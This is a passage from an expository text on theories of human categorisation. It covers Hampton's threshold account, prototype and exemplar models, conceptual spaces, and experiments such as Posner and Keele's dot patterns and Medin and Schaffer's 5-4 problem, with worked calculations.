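A defender of definitions can reply that the participants did not know enough about the items. This was true of a few items, such as euglena, a single-celled organism that participants had to accept or reject as an animal. But people also disagreed about whether a woman is an animal, and everyone knows what a woman is. When Hampton asked people why they had called an item "intermediate", 25% of the reasons they chose concerned a lack of knowledge about it, while 31% were that the answer depends on whether one takes the category in a broad or a narrow sense.

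Another reply is that people understand the category differently depending on the purpose they have in mind. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested this by giving people a purpose. One group placed items where most people would expect to find them. Another classified them for an official purpose, such as deciding what should count as furniture so that import taxes would be fair. Neither group was more consistent than a group with no stated purpose.

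A definition can also be vague itself. For example, the definition of a bachelor is vague if adulthood has no exact beginning. Laurence and Margolis accept this reply in principle, but the definition's vagueness must match the category's. Nobody can check this for carpets and furniture without a workable definition of either.

Hampton and Aina tested whether people agree on where the vague region around a category's boundary is, as they should if that region were the only problem. One group answered "definitely yes", "possibly" or "definitely no", and another answered only yes or no. A week later, people with two options repeated 83% of their answers, and those with three repeated 73%. Part of the difference arises because three options give people more ways to change their minds. When only moves into or out of "definitely yes" counted as changes, consistency was 84%, about the same as with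 two options. People were therefore no better at identifying the clear members than at drawing a single boundary. All but one of the 28 participants changed at least one answer from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" or the reverse.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson offers a more radical defence, arguing that words have precise meanings that their users only partly know. People would then disagree about what counts as furniture for the same reason they disagree about which of two rivers is longer. These experiments cannot refute this view, because it concerns what words mean rather than what is in people's heads. But his defence gives up the psychological version of the classical view. As Hampton points out, someone who only partly grasps a precise boundary could well be relying on a prototype.

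### Membership as a threshold on similarity

Hampton's own account explains typicality and membership together. A person compares an item with a representation of the category and accepts it if the similarity is high enough. The same similarity determines how typical the item seems. In Hampton (2007), *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, the two relations are:

**typicality = t(similarity)**

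**degree of membership = m(similarity)**

Neither typicality nor membership decreases as similarity rises. Typicality can keep rising, whereas membership starts at 0, climbs through a borderline region and levels off at 1. Hampton compares this with a teacher who uses the same marks to award grades and to decide who passes. With a pass mark of 40, students who score 45 and 95 both pass, though the second did far better.

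Suppose that similarity to furniture runs from 0 to 10, that typicality equals similarity, and that people accept an item when its similarity exceeds about 5. The exact threshold varies from one judgment to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a "yes" is then the share of the curve that lies below the item's similarity. The similarities here are invented:

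| Item | Similarity and typicality | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 9 | nearly 100% |
| bookcase | 8 | 99.9% |
| rug | 6 | 84% |
| bookends | 5 | 50% |
| cucumber | 1 | nearly 0% |

The chair is more typical than the bookcase, yet both are almost certain members. This answers an objection from the cognitive scientists Osherson and Smith, who argued in 1997 that membership and typicality must come from different psychological processes because robins and penguins are equally birds but not equally typical. In Hampton's account, a single process produces both membership and typicality.

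The evidence for the account is good. Hampton plotted the share of "yes" answers against the typicality ratings for 482 items in 17 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. The points lay close to the kind of S-shaped curve the account predicts. A few items were exceptions, including some that people did not recognise.

However, random variation from one judgment to the next cannot explain all of the disagreement. If each person had an even chance of accepting bookends on each occasion, half of them would change their answer between sessions, about twice the highest rate that Hampton reports. So some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people, who may have different thresholds or weight the same features differently.

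The curve also doesn't show what people compare an item with. Hampton says that it could be a summary of the category or a set of remembered members, and the argument would hardly change. A good fit for furniture also doesn't show that similarity determines membership in every category. By most ordinary standards, 798 is more similar to 799 than to 4, but 798 and 4 are both even numbers.

### Pet fish and sports that are games

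Definitions make concepts easy to combine. If one set of conditions defines pets and another defines fish, a pet fish is anything that meets both sets. Prototypes are harder to combine. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and not an especially good example of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish.

In 1981, Osherson and Smith used combined concepts such as "pet fish" to argue against prototype theory. They paired the theory with fuzzy logic, in which membership ranges from 0 to 1 and membership in "A and B" is the lower of the two separate scores. If a guppy scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, it can score only 0.5 as a pet fish. In the same logic, something that scores 0.5 as an apple also scores 0.5 as an apple that is not an apple, although nothing can be both.

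Hampton accepts that fuzzy logic fails to describe how people combine concepts, but argues that ordinary logic fails too. In experiments, people denied that chess is a sport, yet accepted it as a sport which is a game. If they simply looked for the overlap between sports and games, anything they placed in that overlap would have to be a sport. They also denied that a mushroom is a fruit or that it is a vegetable, but agreed that it must be one of the two. Similarly, they denied that a tent is a dwelling, but accepted it as a dwelling that is not a building.

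Hampton proposes instead that people merge the two prototypes and compare the item with the result. A strong match to one concept can then make up for a weak match to the other. When people judged whether faces showed a "happy child", a face that looked very childlike did not have to look as happy to qualify. Merging also explains a mistake that Hampton and Jönsson found. Most people thought "All ravens are black" more likely to be true than "All jungle ravens are black", although the first statement cannot be true unless the second is. Thinking of jungle animals, which are not usually black, seems to weaken the link between ravens and blackness.

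The philosopher Jerry Fodor draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Fodor argues that people can understand endlessly many new phrases only if the meaning of each phrase comes from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Prototypes do not combine in this way, he argues, so concepts cannot be prototypes, though people may have prototypes in addition to concepts. Hampton suspects that strict logical thinking is a fairly recent cultural skill, which requires people to fix the meanings of their words and hold them constant.

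The experiments show that people do not always combine categories as sets, but they do not show that merging prototypes is enough to explain how people combine them. Many people would expect a pet fish to live in a glass bowl, and neither pets nor fish in general live in one, so the idea must come from knowledge of actual pet fish. Definitions do not explain the bowl either, since they only determine which animals are pet fish. They also have trouble with phrases such as "trout flashlight", an example from *Concepts and Categorization*. The phrase presumably means a flashlight for trout fishing, rather than something that is both a trout and a flashlight.

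### Pizzas, coins and altered animals

People can also judge an object to be more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. In a 1989 study, the psychologist Lance Rips described a round object between a US quarter and a pizza in size. People thought it was more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. Hampton cites a similar case from the same work, about a sphere that is larger than a basketball and smaller than a watermelon by the same amount. The watermelon is the likelier answer. Coins and basketballs have fixed sizes, while pizzas and watermelons vary.

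These cases are a problem for a prototype that records only the average size of a category's members, but less of a problem for one that also records how much the members vary. Hampton accepts the criticism of the simpler theory and recommends extending that theory. The effect also seems to depend on how people approach the task. When Smith and Sloman repeated the coin study in 1994, they found the split between similarity and membership only when participants thought aloud. Explaining a decision may encourage people to look for a rule, and quarters have one because a mint sets their size.

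Frank Keil's experiments, also published in 1989, are harder to reconcile with similarity. Keil told children about a skunk that came to look and behave like a cat. Older children said that it was still a skunk. But when a coffeepot was made into a bird feeder, they accepted that it was now a bird feeder. Adults reason about animals in the same way. A convincing toy tiger is not a tiger, but, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a bird without its feathers is still a bird, and a tame, toothless albino tiger with three legs is still a tiger.

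One reply is that similarity can include more than appearance. According to Hampton (1998), the attributes in research on prototypes have always included some that people can't see, such as what a thing is for. An animal's parentage or internal organs could then count as features too. But if having skunk parents outweighs all visible features combined, parentage is close to a necessary condition, and overall similarity has little effect on how the animal is classified.

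Keil's results do not restore the classical view either. Children who insist that the animal is still a skunk cannot say what makes it one. They seem to believe that skunks share some hidden property that causes their appearance and behaviour, much as people could talk about smallpox before anyone knew its cause. Some psychologists therefore hold that concepts contain small theories of how features cause one another. Hampton regards these theories as richer prototypes that include relations between features as well as the features. This may be right, but such a prototype contains much more than the lists of shared attributes that Rosch and Mervis collected.

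### Things to take from a burning house

People can also form a category on the spot to serve a goal. Lawrence Barsalou's best-known example is things to take out of a burning house, which might include children, pets, photographs and jewellery. These share few attributes apart from being worth saving, yet people find some much better examples than others.

Barsalou found in 1985 that typicality in categories defined by a goal depends on how well an item serves the goal, not on how much it resembles the other members. The best food for a weight-loss diet would have no calories, whereas the average diet food has some. Typicality here is closeness to an ideal, which can lie at the edge of the category or beyond any real member. Goals also affect ordinary categories. For instance, a weapon's effectiveness influences how typical people find it. Hampton reports that in later work by Medin and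 Atran, people who were not students relied much more on ideals than on similarity, whereas Rosch's ratings came from students.

Hampton's solution is to let closeness to an ideal supplement similarity for some concepts, such as "bully", whose more extreme cases are better examples. The threshold account still works if membership and typicality both rise along the same scale. But a single condition, such as "worth carrying out of a fire", then determines both, whereas many overlapping features determined them for chairs and birds. This is closer to a definition with a vague term than to a family resemblance.

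### Numbers, laws, animals and furniture

The classical view fits numbers and geometric figures best. People who know the definition use it to settle what belongs to the category, and a prototype explains only which examples they recognise quickly and where they tend to make mistakes.

Legal categories also have definitions, but only because someone has stipulated them. The participants asked to apply imaginary import taxes had a legal purpose but no legal definition, and they were as inconsistent as the other participants. A stipulated rule can also give a category a sharp boundary without being a classical definition. In 1994, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual explicitly adopted prototype definitions of mental disorders, under which a patient qualifies by having a certain number of the listed symptoms. If a rule requires any five of nine symptoms, each patient either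 meets it or does not, yet no single symptom is necessary. Written with "and" and "or", the rule would have to list 126 combinations of five symptoms.

Neither view fits biological kinds well. Similarity guides quick judgments about birds and fish, but people defer to facts about ancestry or internal structure, even facts they do not know. Malt observes that natural kind concepts seem to have something much more like a core than artefact concepts do, although people often cannot state it. Everyday and scientific categories can also differ, and Hampton warns that the average person's concept of a fish is not the biologist's.

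Furniture, tools and other artefacts suit the threshold account best. It is hard to decide whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance because there is no clear boundary between the two categories, and learning more about televisions would not help. Members of a narrower artefact category also do not always belong to the wider one, as they must if the conditions for the narrower category include those for the wider one. People told Hampton that a car headlight is a kind of lamp and that a lamp is a kind of furniture, but a headlight is clearly not furniture. It resembles other lamps because it gives light, whereas the lamps that count as furniture resemble tables and chairs because they stand in a room.

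## What the word prototype refers to

In Hampton's threshold account, people accept an item as furniture when it is similar enough to what psychologists usually call the prototype. The word has been used in three senses. It can mean a pattern in people's judgements, in which some members of a category count as better examples than others. It can mean a mental representation that people store and compare new items with. It can also mean a point in a feature space, which a computer program can use whether or not people mentally represent such a point. Evidence for a prototype in one of these senses is not necessarily evidence for a prototype in the others.

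### Rosch's four disclaimers

In 1978 Rosch wrote that by "prototype" she had generally meant the cases that people rate as the clearest examples of a category. She was replying to the many readers who took her to claim that the mind stores one ideal bird and one ideal chair, and she added four disclaimers.

Rosch called speaking of "a prototype" "a convenient grammatical fiction", because the data are judgements of how typical many different items are. Some laboratory categories do have a literal prototype, because the experimenter drew one and made the other members from it. For everyday categories, Rosch thought that anyone who spoke of a single prototype had either misread the data or adopted "a covert theory of mental representation". She compared asking whether something is or is not the prototype with asking exactly where a category ends. Wittgenstein pointed out that two neighbours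 usually know whose land they are standing on without an exact boundary line, and people can likewise tell clear cases from less clear ones.

Prototypes are also not a theory of how people process categories. A person might match an item against a template, a list of features or a description of how its parts fit together, and each of these allows several methods of matching. The findings do rule out any theory that predicts people confirm good and bad examples of a category equally fast, or that they search through a category at random.

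Prototypes are not a theory of how people represent categories, since people might store a category as an image or as a set of statements. Rosch thought that many formats could account for all the findings, but that necessary and sufficient attributes alone probably could not.

The last disclaimer was about how children learn categories. A child might learn what a coat is by counting how often each attribute occurs, by remembering individual coats and comparing new ones with them, or by hearing an adult say, "Now that's a real coat." Here too, the findings can rule out some possibilities but don't establish which one is correct. For example, if children cannot yet attend to attributes separately, they cannot be counting them.

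According to Hampton, Rosch doubted that prototypes represent concepts in the mind. But Murphy (2002) notes in *Theories* that her writing often encouraged readers to think they do. For instance, she had reported that typical members tend to have average values on attributes such as size, which makes it tempting to picture the prototype as a stored average.

### An ideal dog or a weighted list

Psychologists who want a theory of representation have proposed several kinds of prototype. The simplest is a single best example, such as one ideal dog. Murphy doubts that this could work for most categories, because no single bird could represent penguins, hummingbirds and ostriches. An ideal dog also carries no information about how much dogs vary, and they vary far more than cats.

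The more widely held proposal is that a prototype is a list of weighted features that summarises the whole category. For dogs, "short hair" might have a high weight, "long hair" a lower one and "hairless" a very low one. A new animal's score rises by the weight of each feature it shares with the list and falls for each mismatch. If the score passes a threshold, the animal counts as a dog. No possible dog could have every feature on the list. Hampton makes the same point about apples, which can be red, green, brown or yellow, although an apple with all these colours at once would not be typical.

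A bare list is too permissive, however. Some birds fly and some do not, and nothing in the list prevents a person from concluding that a particular bird does both. The list also omits how the parts fit together, so a bird with its beak and eyes on opposite sides of its head could still match it. Murphy therefore regards the list as shorthand for a schema, a structured description with slots such as "head colour" that competing values can fill.

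### Dot patterns with an unseen centre

In 1968 the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele tested whether people extract the centre of a category from its members. They created each category from a prototype, a random pattern of nine dots. They moved the dots to make distorted versions and showed learners only those versions.

*Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks* (Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) describes the third of these experiments. Learners practised on four distortions from each of three categories and made an average of 37.5 errors before mastering them. They then classified some of these patterns again, along with the unseen prototypes and new distortions. They did about as well on the prototypes as on the practised patterns, less well on new mild distortions, and worst on new strong ones.

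This shows that people respond to the centre of a category even if they have never seen it, but not that they had stored it. In their abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, which distributes a version of the experiment, Posner and Keele leave open whether people work out the prototype while they learn or only when they first see it in the test. In the second case, people had no prototype in memory before they saw it in the test.

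Later experiments added a delay of several days between learning and test. People forgot more about the patterns they had practised than about the prototype, as one would expect if they store both and the individual patterns fade faster. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, suggested that similarities among remembered patterns might explain both results without a prototype, an idea developed in models that store every case.

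How steeply performance falls away from the centre can help distinguish the explanations. *Categorization* (2016), a review of research on animals, points out that a new item can be arbitrarily close to a single central point, but can never be close to all of the scattered cases at once. Suppose the remembered cases are (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5), so that their average, the prototype, is (0, 0). If a new item moves from the centre to (1, 0), its distance from the prototype rises from 0 to 1, while its average distance from the four cases rises only from 5 to about 5.05. Performance should therefore fall steeply if new items are compared with the prototype, but only slightly if they are compared with the cases.

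Smith and Minda (2002), in *Distinguishing prototype based and exemplar based processes*, found steep declines when people learned dot patterns, and concluded that people compare new patterns with a prototype. But the method may exaggerate the effect, because experimenters usually place a prototype's dots near the middle of the grid so that its distortions will fit. This makes prototypes more compact than their distortions, and people rate compact patterns as slightly more likely to belong to a category even when they have learned no category. The steep declines are therefore evidence for stored prototypes, but weaker evidence than they first appear.

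Van Maldegem and colleagues gave the same task to three image-recognition neural networks. People had treated the prototypes and the practised patterns alike, but none of the networks did. Two of them classified the unseen prototypes more accurately than the new distortions.

### Faces and suburbs

Dot patterns have no obvious features, so it is hard to say what people compare. *Pattern recognition and categorization* (Reed, 1972) used simple drawn faces that differed only in forehead height, eye spacing, nose length and mouth height, so each face could be treated as a point with four coordinates. Participants saw two categories of faces and decided which category each new face belonged to.

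Reed compared 18 versions of four basic models of how people sort faces into two categories. One model used the cue validity of the features, and another used the labels of the nearest one, three or five faces. A third chose the category whose members were closer to the new face on average, and the prototype model chose the category whose average face was closer to it. In three of the four experiments, the average-distance and prototype models predicted people's choices best, provided that they gave more weight to the features that best separated the two categories.

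These two models are hard to tell apart for a mathematical reason. If a category has members a₁ to aₙ with average a, then for any new item x:

**average of |x − aᵢ|² = |x − a|² + average of |aᵢ − a|².**

The last term is the category's own spread, which does not depend on x. So when two categories have equal spread, comparing average squared distances gives the same answer as comparing squared distances from the prototypes. Reed's models used unsquared distances, so the two comparisons agreed only approximately.

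Reed therefore looked for other evidence. Reed and Friedman (1973), in *Perceptual vs conceptual categorization*, report that participants classified one category's prototype correctly 92% of the time and an equally distant control face 75%. For the other category, the figures were 88% and 46%. Many participants also said they had compared the new faces with an abstract image of each category.

Reed and Friedman then replaced the faces with descriptions of people from two suburbs. Each suburb had five residents, described by age, income, number of children and years of education after high school. The average resident of Suburb A was 39, earned $10,000, and had 4.2 children and two years of education after high school. For Suburb B, the averages were 31 years old, $8,400, 2.6 children and 1.6 years of education after high school. A prototype of this kind cannot be a real member of the category,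 because nobody has a fractional number of children.

This time, the 123 participants classified the prototypes no more reliably than the control descriptions. The average-distance model also predicted their choices best, although 57% reported a prototype strategy and only 13% an average-distance one. Some participants relied on their existing beliefs about suburbs. One gave extra weight to age, believing that people prefer neighbours of a similar age. The average an experimenter calculates may therefore be the wrong prototype for people who already have their own idea of the category.

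Participants could look back at the two categories throughout both studies. The results for faces are good evidence that people can use an average when comparing things, but they provide little evidence about what people keep in memory.

### The nearest-prototype rule and its straight boundary

Reed's prototype model uses the nearest-prototype rule, which gives a new item the label of the closest prototype. The rule needs only a feature space, a distance measure and one point per category, so a computer program can apply it as easily as a person can.

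Suppose a lender records each applicant's income, x₁, and savings, x₂, in tens of thousands of dollars. The average refused applicant is a = (1, 1), and the average approved applicant is b = (5, 3). A new applicant, x = (2, 3), earns $20,000 and has $30,000 in savings. The squared distances are:

**|x − a|² = (2 − 1)² + (3 − 1)² = 5**

**|x − b|² = (2 − 5)² + (3 − 3)² = 9**

The applicant is closer to a, so the lender refuses the loan.

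The boundary between the two labels consists of the points that are equally far from a and b. Write a·x for a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and |a|² for a·a. Multiplying out the squared distances and setting them equal gives:

**|x|² − 2a·x + |a|² = |x|² − 2b·x + |b|²**

The term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

**2(b − a)·x = |b|² − |a|²**

This is the equation of a straight line. In the example, b − a is (4, 2), |b|² is 34 and |a|² is 2, so the equation is 8x₁ + 4x₂ = 32, or 2x₁ + x₂ = 8. The line passes through (3, 2), the midpoint between the prototypes, and is perpendicular to the line joining them. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent.

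The result depends on using straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Reed also tested city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each feature. By that measure, the applicant is 3 units from both prototypes, exactly on the boundary, and the boundary has bends in it.

With Euclidean distance, the lender could replace both prototypes with a linear rule, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. This rule would approve anyone whose savings plus twice their income exceed $80,000. The new applicant's total is $70,000, so the lender still refuses. The two methods agree on every possible applicant, but they suggest different explanations. In a refusal letter, the lender could write, "You resemble the people we refuse more than the people we approve," or it could tell the applicant that they were $10,000 short. Only the second explanation makes it clear that another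 $5,000 of income would bring them to the boundary.

The decisions are not enough to identify the method that produced them. Even if the lender is known to have used prototypes, the decisions do not determine which ones, because (2, 1.5) and (4, 2.5) give the same line. Likewise, if a prototype model predicts every choice a person makes, a linear rule may predict them all too. The weighted list that Murphy describes is a linear rule when each feature is either present or absent, because it adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold.

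Judgements of typicality can distinguish the two even when their decisions are the same. An applicant who earns $200,000 and has $100,000 in savings is far above the threshold, so the linear rule makes them a very clear case for approval. But they are more than 16 units from b, so by distance from the prototype they are a very poor example of an approved applicant. Typicality ratings like those Rosch collected therefore contain information that a list of accepted and rejected items leaves out.

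### Unequal spread and separate clusters

Because the rule stores only one point per category, it ignores how much the members vary. Rips's case of the basketball and the watermelon illustrates this problem. If basketballs average 24 centimetres across with a standard deviation of 0.5, and watermelons average 34 with a standard deviation of 5, the boundary lies halfway, at 29. A 27-centimetre object therefore counts as a basketball, though it is six standard deviations above the average for basketballs and only 1.4 below the average for watermelons.

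Dividing each distance by the category's standard deviation corrects this. An object then counts as a basketball if it is between about 22.9 and 24.9 centimetres across, and as a watermelon otherwise. With two features, the boundary becomes a circle around the less variable category, because the squared terms no longer cancel. The classifier is then no longer linear in the original features, and it has to store a standard deviation as well as a point for each category.

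People seem to learn something about how much a category's examples vary. Posner and Keele found that people classified highly distorted new patterns better when the patterns they had practised on varied more. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) report in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* that Posner and Keele themselves argued that people must store more than the prototype.

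A category can also consist of separate clusters. Suppose a program has to recognise uncomfortable rooms, and half of its examples of them are at 5°C and half at 35°C. Their average is 20°C, which is also the average of the comfortable rooms. The two categories therefore have the same prototype, and the rule cannot distinguish them. Storing the spread would help here, but a simpler remedy is to give uncomfortable rooms two prototypes, one cold and one hot.

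Single exceptions cause a similar problem. A whale may be closer to the average fish than to the average mammal, and practice will not help someone who compares it only with those two averages. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (2026) makes this point about laboratory categories with such exceptions. In one condition of the experiments it analyses, people got better at classifying the exceptions with practice, which a model with one fixed prototype per category cannot explain.

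A model that adds a prototype for every cluster and every exception eventually stores every case. Zubek and Kuncheva therefore see the number of stored points as the only technical difference between prototype theories and theories based on remembered cases. Machine-learning researchers often use "prototype" for any point in the reference set, including invented points that could not correspond to any real object. Such a point may help separate two categories without being typical of either.

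### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors built a general theory of concepts on this geometry in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities such as temperature, weight, pitch or hue. Objects are points in the space, and concepts are regions of it. Gärdenfors proposes that natural categories are convex, which means that if two points belong to a category, so does every point on the straight line between them. For example, if two shades are both red, any shade between them should also be red.

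Assigning each point to its nearest prototype by Euclidean distance produces convex regions, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. With two prototypes, each category occupies one side of a straight boundary. With more prototypes, a category's region contains the points closer to its prototype than to any other. This region is the overlap of several such sides, so it is also convex. A few prototypes can therefore divide an entire space into categories, as a few best examples of colours might divide the whole range of shades. Colours suit the theory well, since Hampton reports that people agree more about the best examples of a colour than about where one colour ends and the next begins.

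Other categories fit less well. Uncomfortable room temperatures do not form a convex region, because comfortable temperatures lie between those that are too cold and those that are too hot. If the rule allows for how much each category varies, the region for watermelons on size alone is not convex either, because basketballs occupy a gap in the middle of it. Gärdenfors could reply that discomfort is not a natural category, and that watermelons also differ from basketballs in weight and texture. But if a theorist may add dimensions until a region becomes convex, the proposal is hard to test. It makes a firm prediction only when the dimensions are fixed in advance by something other than the category, such as similarity ratings.

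Such ratings do not always behave like distances. In any space, the direct route from A to C cannot be longer than the route through B. Reed and Friedman had five students rate all 496 pairs of their descriptions, and between 3% and 17% of each student's ratings broke this condition, compared with 10% to 32% for the faces. Averaging the ratings across people reduced the violations to 5% for both the descriptions and the faces, so a space describes the group better than it describes the individual.

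Distance is also the same in both directions, while similarity often depends on which item is compared to which. Rosch found that when people fill in "x is virtually y", they reliably put the more typical item second. Hampton cites 2004 work by Verbeemen and colleagues, which found that a non-spatial model of similarity fits some everyday categories better than a spatial one. For those categories, a weighted list of features may describe the prototype better than a point does.

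## Exemplar models, which categorise by remembered cases

An exemplar model assumes that people remember individual cases, called exemplars, together with their category labels, and classify a new item by its similarity to those cases. They store no summary of the category. Exemplar models can explain much of the evidence for prototypes, including why people accurately classify the average of a category's members even when they have never seen it.

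### The context model

Medin and Schaffer published the first influential model of this kind, the context model, in 1978. In their account, a new item brings similar cases to mind, along with their labels. They claimed that people classify without using knowledge about whole categories, not that people lack such knowledge.

The model compares the new item with each stored case, one feature at a time. A match contributes 1, and a mismatch contributes a number between 0 and 1, which is lower for features the person attends to. Multiplying these numbers gives the similarity. If a mismatch in colour contributes 0.5 and a mismatch in shape contributes 0.1, a case that differs in both has a similarity of 0.05.

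Because the model multiplies similarities across features, one serious mismatch can outweigh many matches. A mannequin looks like a human being in most respects, but people don't categorise it as one because it isn't alive. Being alive can therefore work almost like a necessary condition, although the model contains no definitions.

Multiplying also makes close matches count for more. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. Two cases that each differ from the new item in two features have a total similarity of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If one case differs in one feature and the other in three, the total is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, although the average number of mismatches is the same.

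Finally, the model adds up the similarities to all the stored cases in each category. With S_A as the total for category A and S_B as the total for category B:

**probability of answering A = S_A / (S_A + S_B).**

People could behave this way without consulting every memory. If they retrieved a single case, with a probability proportional to its similarity to the new item, and gave its label, the probability of each answer would be the same.

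### Distance, sensitivity and attention

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the model in the mid-1980s to features that vary continuously, such as size. His generalised context model treats each case as a point in a feature space. For a new item x and a stored case y with m features:

**distance = c × (w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + ... + wₘ|xₘ − yₘ|)**

**similarity = e^(−distance)**

The attention weights, w₁ to wₘ, are never negative and add up to 1, so more attention to one feature means less for the others. The sensitivity, c, sets how fast similarity falls with distance. When c is high, only near-identical cases affect the answer. The rule for choosing a category is unchanged. For features that people perceive as a single whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, modellers usually replace the sum of differences with straight-line distance.

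When every feature is either 0 or 1, this model is equivalent to the context model. A mismatch on feature k multiplies the similarity by e^(−c × wₖ). With four equal weights of 0.25 and a sensitivity c of 6.44, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.2.

The weight given to each feature can change while the remembered cases stay the same. Size helps to tell dogs from cats and tameness does not, but tameness helps to tell dogs from wolves. Someone who had remembered only the animals' sizes would have no memory of their tameness to draw on when first meeting a wolf. As Medin and Schaffer point out, someone who remembers whole animals can start attending to tameness when it becomes useful.

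### The 5-4 problem

Medin and Schaffer designed a small set of categories for which the context model and prototype models make opposite predictions. Psychologists call it the 5-4 problem because category A has five members and category B has four. Each item has four binary features, written as 1 or 0.

The most common values in A form the pattern 1111, which serves as its prototype. The prototype of B is 0000, although its members are evenly split on the second feature. The table compares predictions from the context model, with 0.2 for every mismatch, with the average number of errors that people made while learning:

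| Item | Category | Mismatches with own prototype | Model's probability of the right answer | Errors by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 1 | 0.76 | 4.9 |
| 1010 | A | 2 | 0.92 | 3.3 |
| 1011 | A | 1 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 1101 | A | 1 | 0.82 | 4.8 |
| 0111 | A | 1 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.70 | 5.5 |
| 0110 | B | 2 | 0.70 | 5.2 |
| 0001 | B | 1 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| 0000 | B | 0 | 0.95 | 3.1 |

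The crucial items are 1110 and 1010. The similarities of 1110 to the five members of A are 1 (itself), 0.2, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 1.32. Its similarities to the members of B are 0.2, 0.2, 0.0016 and 0.008, which sum to about 0.41. The probability of answering A is 1.32/1.73, or 0.76. For 1010, the totals are 1.416 and 0.128, which give a probability of 0.92. The probability is lower for 1110 because it differs by one feature from two members of B, while 1010 differs by one feature from two members of A and none of B.

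A prototype model instead ranks 1110 ahead of 1010, because the two items differ only in the second feature, where 1110 matches the prototype of A and 1010 does not. Changing the feature weights cannot put 1010 ahead. If a person gives the second feature no weight, the model makes the two items equally easy.

Thirty-two volunteers learned the categories from cards showing shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. They went through the nine cards up to 16 times and found out after each answer whether it was right. They made reliably fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, as the context model predicts. The simple model in the table also ranks the nine items in the same order as the error counts, except that it reverses the two easiest. When Medin and Schaffer fitted a separate value for each feature, the predicted and actual rankings of errors correlated at 0.99. The correlation was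 0.81 for the best model that added up the features separately, as prototype models do.

A later test without feedback was less decisive. People put 1010 in A 88% of the time and 1110 78% of the time, but the difference in their confidence ratings was not reliable. The two models also predicted the ranking of the test answers about equally well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.79. When Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with drawn faces, people put each item in A 97% of the time in the test. All 14 people who had mastered the faces responded faster to 1010, but 18 others never mastered them. The 5-4 problem is therefore good evidence about what makes an item hard to learn, but weaker evidence about how people classify it after learning.

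### Prototype effects without a prototype

The learners in this experiment never saw 1111 during training, but in the test they put it in A 94% of the time, more often than the practised item 1110. The context model predicts this too. With a similarity factor of 0.2 per mismatch, 1111 has a 0.90 probability of going into A, because it differs by only one feature from four of A's five members. Posner and Keele's learners may have recognised the unseen centre of a dot pattern for the same reason.

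The model can also explain why people forget practised items faster than a prototype. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting as a loss of distinctness, so that a mismatch lowers similarity less. If the value of a mismatch rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in the 5-4 problem, average accuracy on the nine practised items falls from 91% to 70%, while accuracy on the prototype, 1111, falls only from 95% to 81%. The practised items fall further because they lose the advantage of matching their own memories exactly, which 1111 never had.

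The same memories help to predict which new items people will mistake for old ones. In another of Medin and Schaffer's experiments, people correctly called a new card "new" 38% of the time when it was one feature away from two practised cards, and 24% when it was one feature away from four. Nosofsky later explored whether summed similarity can also explain typicality in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*. Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance score has nearly the same form, since it is also a sum over the members of a category.

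Experiments with dot patterns provide some evidence that distinguishes between the theories. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, note that people classify practised patterns better than new ones that are equally far from the prototype. A model that stores only the prototype cannot explain this difference, but a person could store both a prototype and some individual patterns.

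### Objections to small, difficult categories

By 2000, at least thirty sets of results had come from the 5-4 problem, and many psychologists took them as strong support for exemplar models. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda thought this support depended on the categories the experimenters had chosen. The problem has only nine items, shown repeatedly, so people may memorise each item with its label. The categories also overlap so much that people have little reason to look for what their members have in common. They are also hard to learn. Zubek and Kuncheva cite a study in which only 36 of 96 people completed an error-free run through all nine items within 32 attempts.

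In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda argue that exemplar models fit these results better only because they reproduce people's advantage on practised items. Other models fit equally well when given a way to reproduce it. Medin and Schaffer's test results are consistent with this, since their rival model came so close only after they added a term for memory of practised items. Smith and Minda also report that exemplar theory predicts an important qualitative result that does not appear in the thirty data sets overall.

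People must do more than memorise labels, however. If they learned nine unrelated labels, resemblances between items would not affect their errors, but the errors in the table follow those resemblances closely.

*Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) had earlier tested larger categories whose members were more alike. Students sorted 14 nonsense words into two groups. Each word had six letters, with two possible letters in each position. One group was built around a prototype such as "gafuzi" and the other around "wysero", which has a different letter in every position. In one version, each group had seven words: the prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five letters with the other group's prototype.

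They then fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers at successive stages. Their measure of error is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual proportions of answers, so lower numbers are better. For the version with exceptions, the averages were:

| Experiment | Stage | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 392 trials | first 168 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
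| 392 trials | last 168 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 560 trials | first 168 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 560 trials | last 168 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

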